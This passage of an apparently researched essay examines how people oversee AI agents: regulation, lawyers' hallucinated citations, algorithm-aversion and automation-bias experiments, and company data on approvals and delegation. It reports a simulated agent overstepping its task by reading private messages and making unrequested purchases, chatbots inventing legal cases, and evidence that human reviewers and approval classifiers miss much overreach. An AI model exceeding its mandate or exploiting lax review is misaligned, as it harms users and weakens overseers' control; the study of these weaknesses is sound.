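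Britain has since reversed the default for most such decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in early 2026, generally allows these decisions if the organization informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If a lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants and 20 of them ask for a person, an employee may have to examine only those 20 cases.

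British financial regulators discuss autonomy as a matter of degree. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were "semi-autonomous", meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents. In January 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI in retail finance that covers more autonomous systems.

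The regulators have not used these categories to set a required number of human approvals. They rely heavily on the Senior Managers Regime, which makes a named executive answerable for each major part of a financial firm. That executive remains answerable however much of the work software does, so the regime is compatible with delegating work to software in very large pieces.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, a bill in the US Senate, takes a similar approach to consumer agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require agents to keep records and to act under documented, revocable authorization of limited scope. A user could give that authorization once for a whole project.

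### Whether a professional duty produces real checking

Court filings are a good test of professional duties because a lawyer can check within minutes whether a case exists, and the penalty is public. If she cites a case that an AI system invented, her opponent or the judge may well find out.

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had produced. When challenged, they submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and criticized them for failing as gatekeepers.

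The legal scholar Damien Charlotin has collected such cases since April 2025 in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database had 129 cases when The Decoder covered it in 2025 (*Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

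The growing total shows that a personal duty, backed by sanctions, has failed many times to prevent unchecked filings. It does not measure the share of lawyers who neglect to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no invented cases. Because the total is cumulative, it can't fall, and it grows when more people use AI, when judges look harder and when Charlotin finds older decisions. Many of the entries also involve people representing themselves, who have no license to lose.

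The quarterly figures are more informative, and they have been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a 19% drop. He had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, though that number will probably rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. If he is right about the cause, better tools have reduced these errors more than professional discipline has.

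The database probably misses many invented citations, because it can count one only if a court notices it and mentions it in a decision. Scientific publishing gives some idea of how many errors reviewers can miss. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

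Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with false quotations from real cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that the quotations were false, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed what the courts had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* covers a group of lawyers who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them.

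These lawyers had strong reason to check, at least the second time. Their failures suggest that a general duty does not reliably produce careful review, although the database does not include the many lawyers who do check. Heavier penalties may help. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that one New York lawyer lost his client's case as a sanction and had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his AI use.

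More specific duties may help too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". But software can do much of this checking, and Charlotin has built a tool that does. As such tools improve, lawyers could still sign their filings but do less of the checking themselves.

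### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Some scholars oppose oversight rules altogether because of evidence that people oversee machines badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a faulty recommendation. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should reject, and shifts responsibility for failures onto frontline staff.

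Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that often accuses honest claimants of fraud. Legislators may allow it if the agency promises that an official will review each accusation. If the officials then confirm nearly every accusation, the review does little to protect claimants, but the agency can still cite it when criticized.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

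In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share many of Green's doubts but point out that people do more than correct errors. An official can also give a claimant a hearing, take responsibility for the outcome or slow down a process that would otherwise run too fast. A reviewer who catches few mistakes may therefore still be worth having, provided that lawmakers are clear about why she is there. If legislators repealed the duty to review accusations without replacing it, the agency could run the same faulty software with nobody looking at it.

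Green's demand for evidence seems right, and few of the rules described here would meet it. But his criticism applies less directly to people who plan at an intermediate grain, such as an accountant who chooses an agent's subgoals. The research he relies on mainly concerns people who respond to an algorithm's recommendation, as an approver does. The accountant has to form her own view of the work before the agent produces anything. That might keep her better informed, but experiments would need to test this, and lawmakers have rarely tried to require people to choose the subgoals.

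### What keeps these rules in place, and what removes them

Professional bodies are often the most effective defenders of these rules. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and unions defend minimum crews on aircraft and trains. But their influence depends on their legal position. Utah's medical board could object to the Doctronic pilot but had no power to stop it.

Public opinion may also help keep people involved. In a Pew survey published in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Patients may feel differently about a prescription renewal that takes minutes and costs $4. Fierce Healthcare quotes a Doctronic founder calling repeat use "off the charts", but the company has an interest in saying so.

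Slow legislatures keep old rules in place and delay new ones. Laws restricting prescribing have lasted for more than a century partly because changing them takes effort, and the EU has postponed Article 14 before it applied to most systems. Waivers can avoid this delay. Utah's legislature created its waiver program in 2024, and officials can now suspend particular rules by agreement with a company, without another vote.

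The best argument for using that power is the shortage of physicians, because a patient who can't get an appointment gains little from a rule that only a physician may renew her prescription. The United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, according to a projection cited in Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The director of Utah's AI office told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that efficient use of the health workforce was "a huge concern".

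Cost is also a reason to review fewer renewals. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each renewal, review costs $7.50, almost twice the $4 Doctronic charges. Checking one renewal in ten would cut the average to 75 cents. Doctronic can afford to review every renewal during a small trial, but probably not for millions of patients at its current price. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

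Competition between jurisdictions could spread the change. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Other states are resisting. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title (Quarles, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*), although this does not by itself stop AI from doing nurses' work. Quarles asks whether a pharmacy in another state can safely accept a renewal that an AI system issued in Utah.

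Federal law is a more serious obstacle, because a state cannot waive it. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device that requires federal review. For now the obstacle is mostly theoretical. The Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

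Utah is already considering what could follow the pilots. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 new proposals and lists several possible long-term models. One keeps AI under a physician's oversight. Another would let an AI system hold a license to prescribe, much like a physician's. Federal officials would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline it afterward.

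## Experiments on trust after errors and on human review

Even if Utah licensed AI systems to prescribe, doctors and patients could refuse to use them. Such distrust could keep people planning work even where no law requires it, but only if it outlasts the mistakes that caused it. The value of human review also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Controlled experiments offer evidence on both questions, though many last less than an hour.

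### Trust after a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known studies, in which people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model next to the true results. All participants then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's next predictions or their own. In two of the five studies, participants predicted airline traffic from US states instead of student performance, and in one study the alternative to the model's predictions was another participant's.

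People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts of air traffic. Participants who had watched the model were still less willing to bet on it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions had seen it beat the human. The five studies had 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants, and four of them included a comparison group that had not seen the model perform. In those four, the effect of having seen both forecasters, expressed as a correlation, was moderate in the first study (0.38) and small in the other three (0.12 to 0.23).

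People were more lenient toward themselves than toward the model. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's predictions. Seeing the human forecasts go wrong significantly lowered confidence in them in only one study, where the forecaster was someone else.

These experiments can't show how long the aversion lasts, because participants chose only once, soon after the feedback, and the model never improved. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would persuade people to use the model.

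People are also more willing to use an imperfect model when they have a little control over its predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test percentiles were off by 17.5 points on average. Of those who had to use the predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% used the model. That share was 73% among people who could overrule half of the predictions and 76% among those who could move each one by up to ten points. In a second experiment with 1,040 people, similar options raised use from 47% to between 75% and 77%. In a third, with 816 people, use rose from 47% to 71% when people could move each prediction by ten points, and to 68% when they could move it by only two.

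This finding weakens the case that distrust will keep people planning. If two points of adjustment reassure users almost as well as ten, a developer can probably restore their trust with an edit button, without having them choose any subgoals. Even a label may help. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which covers five experiments with 1,167 people, participants relied more on algorithms when a label described them as "learning".

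Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) concluded in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in human forecasts until they saw it make mistakes, so the two results are compatible.

### How trust in language models changes

People seem to trust language models a good deal at the start. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

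In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They had been least sure of their own answer to that question, which probably inflated all three figures. Seeing errors reduced reliance quickly, as the always-wrong model's success rate in changing students' minds fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

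However, the errors had to be visible. Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, people accepted a reliable assistant's advice 67% of the time and an unreliable assistant's advice 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn which assistant to trust. In another of their experiments, people relied on language models more than on human advisers (83% against 65%), and a good record increased reliance on the models more than on the humans.

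In much office work, feedback comes late. If an agent books a cost in the wrong month, the finance director may not find out until the annual audit, after she has accepted many more of its results. How much trust she loses depends on how many mistakes the agent makes, which ones she discovers, and when.

Trust also adjusts slowly when an AI performs well. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. Suppose a user expects an agent to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get seven out of ten tasks right. If it then gets ten more right,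 her estimate should rise to 17 out of 20, or 85%. If she revises it only half that far, it rises to 77.5%.

Her opinion would also carry over to other tasks. In the same experiment, a belief ten points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief three to four points higher at the start of the next. These beliefs largely determined whether people accepted the assistant's output. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) found a similarly close link between trust and intended delegation in 392 trials with 56 people. Intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, however.

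Few experiments follow people beyond one session. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* tracked 427 people as they made forecasts over nine days with the help of inaccurate algorithms. Engineers relied on the algorithms less as the days passed. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested an adviser that was good overall but sometimes gave bad advice. Their 87 participants showed no aversion right after the bad advice, and the estimates suggest they relied on the adviser more as the task went on.

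These results suggest that trust recovers as accuracy improves, but with a lag. That lag would delay the handover of planning from people to AI agents. Nobody in these experiments used an AI for months while it improved, so the length of the delay is unknown.

### What reviewers catch

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

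Errors of commission can be very common, even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 45.5% of those cases correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

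Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how well people notice when an AI agent oversteps. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. In a second group, a model cleared eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

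| Who decides | Overreaching actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model clears some actions and the person decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Participants who approved every action let through about three of the seven overreaching ones. Screening out harmless requests saved time but did not help people catch more overreach. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so their impressions would not have revealed the difference. The detection rates may somewhat understate how well participants did, because Yan counted every action outside the assigned task as overreach, and some participants may have been glad that the agent called the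 airport to confirm a flight.

These reviews were cheap. At a dollar a minute, a person who checked every action spent $2.37 worth of time and blocked about four overreaching actions, or 57 cents per blocked action. If overreach were a hundred times rarer and the reviewer still caught the same share, each catch would cost about $57.

The fewer mistakes reviewers catch, the sooner it becomes cheaper to drop review as error rates fall. In the example of the monthly close, a $20 review that catches every $2,000 mistake pays for itself until the error rate falls below 1%. If the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, the review stops paying for itself below an error rate of 1.7%. If she catches only 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, it stops paying for itself below 5%.

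Reviewers may not know how much they miss. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people who oversaw a coding agent in a controlled study were confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. A preliminary study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

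Adding a person doesn't always improve on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomized trials by Goh and colleagues with GPT-4, now an old model. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In the other, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and doctors using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

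Frequent approval requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links it to users who switch off approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company could therefore be wrong to treat a long run of approvals as proof that an agent is ready for larger tasks.

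All of these experiments planted errors far more often than a good agent would make them. The AI was wrong in 30% of the mammograms and overreached in 39% of the actions in Yan's experiment. The results provide little evidence of how well an accountant would find one wrong entry in 10,000, and she would probably do no better after months of correct results.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

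The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". The more a system can do, the less its operator practices the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

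They argue that an agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than a user can follow, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent also does the work that would have maintained her skills, so she becomes worse at recognizing mistakes. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes later reviews even worse.

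The experiments on automation bias support the claim about shortcuts. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and have not measured it. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and the two most direct studies are of colonoscopy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced AI software for spotting polyps in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

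The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, for example, and younger patients have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the comparison covers only a few months in one country. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients could still explain the drop. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

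A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The figures for inexperienced doctors were 31.9% and 36.3%, but this increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

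The Norwegian trial was larger and planned in advance, but it had only six experienced doctors, and its results don't rule out a modest decline. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Alternating might encourage doctors to rely on AI even on days when they don't have it. For now, skill loss from AI is a reasonable concern without firm evidence. Both studies tested software that marks polyps on a screen during an examination the doctor still performs, so they apply to the oversight of agents only by analogy.

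### Making people decide first

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a long list of remedies, including the following:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as one batch, after software has checked whatever requires no judgment.
- Employers plant known errors to see whether reviewers find them, and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
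- Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and have no output targets that punish careful work.

Reviewing a finished unit as one batch is similar to having a checkpoint after each subgoal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review because related actions are easier to judge together than one at a time. Their reasoning makes sense, but they cite no experiment that compares batches of different sizes.

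The evidence is better for making people decide first, one of several techniques known as *cognitive forcing*. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It can't be a complete solution, though. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues all recorded an answer before interacting with the model, and many still gave up correct answers. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike such designs.

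Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also takes more work as tasks get larger. A radiologist can write down her diagnosis first, but an accountant who reconciled a bank account first would have done the agent's whole job herself. She could do less work by writing down only the closing balance she expects and the two or three suppliers most likely to cause problems, but nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

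Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. People judged better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. A link to the original invoice would probably help the accountant more than a paragraph on why the agent booked it as it did.

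Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for users to adapt. The cost of the remedies is a harder problem, because breaks, practice and slower decisions take paid time, and the review they protect is worth less as mistakes become rarer. Planted errors could keep reviewers attentive even when the agent makes almost no mistakes, but they wouldn't make the review worth its cost.

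### Choosing subgoals

Almost all of this evidence, like the research behind Green's objection to oversight mandates, concerns people reacting to something an AI has already produced. It applies to an accountant reviewing an AI's work at checkpoints, but it does not show what she gains by having chosen the subgoals.

Some research examines plans, usually ones written by an AI. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites a study of everyday tasks in which users easily misjudged agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors. Approving an AI's plan therefore seems to have some of the same weaknesses as approving its results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which is about how people locate errors, mentions an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance. But collaboration includes correcting mistakes and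 supplying missing facts, so the improvement may not have come from planning.

Lumbroso describes delegating an entire mobile app to AI systems by stating what users had to be able to do and why. The systems chose the implementation and gave reasons for each choice, and Lumbroso checked whether each function worked. The account usefully shows how a person might direct the work by stating its purpose, without reading the code. But Lumbroso calls such episodes illustrations and notes that a skilled person might have got good results anyway.

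Yan's experiment is the closest controlled test of deciding in advance what an agent may do, and its result is discouraging. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the agent asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything case by case. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw, and because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later without random assignment. The result also may not apply to planning work, since a rule about spending money is very different from a plan for closing the books.

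No published experiment appears to have compared people who choose an agent's subgoals with people who approve its plan or review only the final result. Researchers could randomly assign accountants to these three roles, give them the same agent and amount of time, and plant the same mistakes in its work, including misread instructions. The experiment would have to run for months, with an agent that rarely errs, to show whether planning keeps people alert. The accountants who chose the subgoals might notice more misreadings, but they might also be slow to see that the plan itself was wrong, since Dietvorst's participants were so forgiving of their own mistakes.

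## Records of how deployed agents are supervised

Records kept by companies that sell AI agents come closer to that months-long experiment than any laboratory study does, because they cover real work over periods when the models improved. But users chose how closely to supervise their agents, so those who supervise loosely may also differ in other ways. Most of the published figures also come from companies with an interest in selling autonomy.

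### Approvals and interruptions

The largest public record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's Claude models write, run and repair software, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies have built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees the other companies' tool calls only one at a time.

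| Measure | First figure | Second figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
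| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
| Other companies' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

A turn runs from a user's instruction until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so new users can reject an action before it happens and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users more often turn approval off and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign that they are still watching.

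That is plausible, but interrupting 9% of turns is not close supervision. At that rate, a typical session of four turns has about a 31% chance of at least one interruption, if turns are independent. At 5%, the chance is 19%. Few of the interruptions clearly change the plan. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% came when the user changed the requirements.

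The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic measured approval rates only among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report came out in February averaged about five a day. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% may reflect the kind of person who uses an agent that much, and some may come from people who would have changed the default settings anyway.

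The 87% and 67% are upper bounds, because Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes reported human involvement where Anthropic's researchers found none. However, the figures leave out any review a company does later, which Anthropic can't see. The gap between simple and complex tasks is more informative than either number. Anthropic gives two explanations for it. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, as one would expect from the checkpoint model. Also, experienced users, who supervise less closely, probably bring the harder tasks.

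Together, these figures show people leaving the *fine* grain. Someone who stops approving single commands but still sets each task has moved from fine to intermediate, and the February data can't show whether she will stay there. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, but the user base was growing fast and newcomers delegate less, which would hide a change among established users. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps also because of the newcomers.

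Anthropic thinks users lag behind what the models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while hardly any turns in Claude Code lasted longer than 45 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the first number measures human working time and the second measures the agent's running time. A lag would still fit the laboratory finding that people revise their trust too slowly, and it would mean that distrust delays greater reliance on agents. *When AI builds itself*, also from Anthropic, reports METR's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours.

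Some checkpoints come from the agent. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches. This may lead people to make planning decisions they would otherwise have left to the agent. However, Anthropic trains its models to ask such questions, and a developer could train a model to ask fewer if customers found them tiresome.

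### Who makes the plan

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, June 2026) examines who made the planning and execution decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read the transcripts and listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It classified each decision as planning (such as setting the goal, the approach or the standard for calling the job finished) or execution (such as picking the files to edit or writing the code), and attributed it to the user or to Claude.

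On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around ten actions. This is the best evidence that an intermediate grain of instruction exists in ordinary use, at least among people who write software with an agent. The number of actions per turn also varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself.

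The 70% figure has two weaknesses as evidence of a stable middle. It is an average over seven months, so it doesn't show whether the share changed during that time. It also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and nobody answers its questions. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. If it accounted for a quarter of all planning decisions and people made a tenth of those, the overall human share would be 55%. These fractions are invented, but any realistic ones would lower the figure.

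Other trends in the sessions suggest that people are handing over larger pieces of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while work around the code, such as deploying programs, analyzing data and writing documents, grew. The estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27%.

There is also some evidence that the person's contribution matters. Claude rated each user's knowledge of the task, as distinct from their programming skill. An accountant who has never programmed can rate as an expert if she states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. Sessions with novices ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7%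 of everyone else.

These comparisons hold the type of work, its value and the month constant. But the rating of expertise and the verdict on success come from the same transcript, so users may look more expert because their sessions went well. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of it. Experts also delegated more per instruction, setting off 12 actions at a time compared with five for novices. If expertise keeps people in the process, it also lets them make fewer, larger decisions.

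Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, which would indicate that models had begun to supply the judgment themselves. This would be a better warning sign than approval rates because it helps show whether the person still has anything to add.

### What replaced the approval click

Developers have already begun to automate the approval of single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that asking before every file change and command is safe but prevents users from starting a large task and walking away, so some had switched the checks off altogether. In auto mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, checks before each action runs whether it could be destructive, for instance by deleting files in bulk.

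The approvals it replaced may have involved little scrutiny. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. That rate is consistent with users approving requests with little checking, but it doesn't prove they did, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 93% of requests were harmless.

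The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, because people tire of confirming, but notes that it would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The participants in Yan's experiment let through about 40% of the overreaching actions when they had to approve each one. The two tests differ too much to rank people against the classifier, but they show why a company might replace human approval with the classifier, which only has to do better than a tired person and costs far less.

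Anthropic concludes from its February data that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, though the experiments on approval fatigue support it. The advice leaves open whether a rule could sensibly require approval of each subgoal, which would mean about four decisions in a typical session, compared with about 40 for step-by-step approval.

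### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies use their own agents earlier and more heavily than most customers can, so their practices may indicate what other firms will do later. But they also employ unusually capable supervisors and do work that is easy to test with software, so an accounting firm might adopt the same practices years later or settle on different ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November report with the same main title describe how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose as follows.

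| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so improvement in the models could account for only part of the rise. If a researcher had delegated 100 of the shorter tasks in March, 77 would have failed or needed help. If she had delegated 300 in October, 162 would have. The share of tasks completed without help doubled, from 23% to 46%, but the number of problems she had to deal with also roughly doubled because she delegated more. For a while, better agents can leave people with more supervising to do, even as each agent runs for longer between decisions.

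The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users). A researcher can reasonably let agents do the monitoring tasks unsupervised and break the coding tasks into smaller pieces. The grain of delegation then depends on the type of task, and one person at a firm could use both coarse and intermediate delegation.

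In its September report, OpenAI said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. It also said that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that very little of the text agents produced was high-level planning. The last finding is weak evidence about who plans. A one-page plan may lead to thousands of pages of code, so an agent could write every plan and still devote hardly any of its output to planning.

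Anthropic's staff seem to hand over larger pieces of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. By the first measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the person's role is much closer to assigning a whole task than to choosing each subgoal. No part of the work was fully autonomous, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

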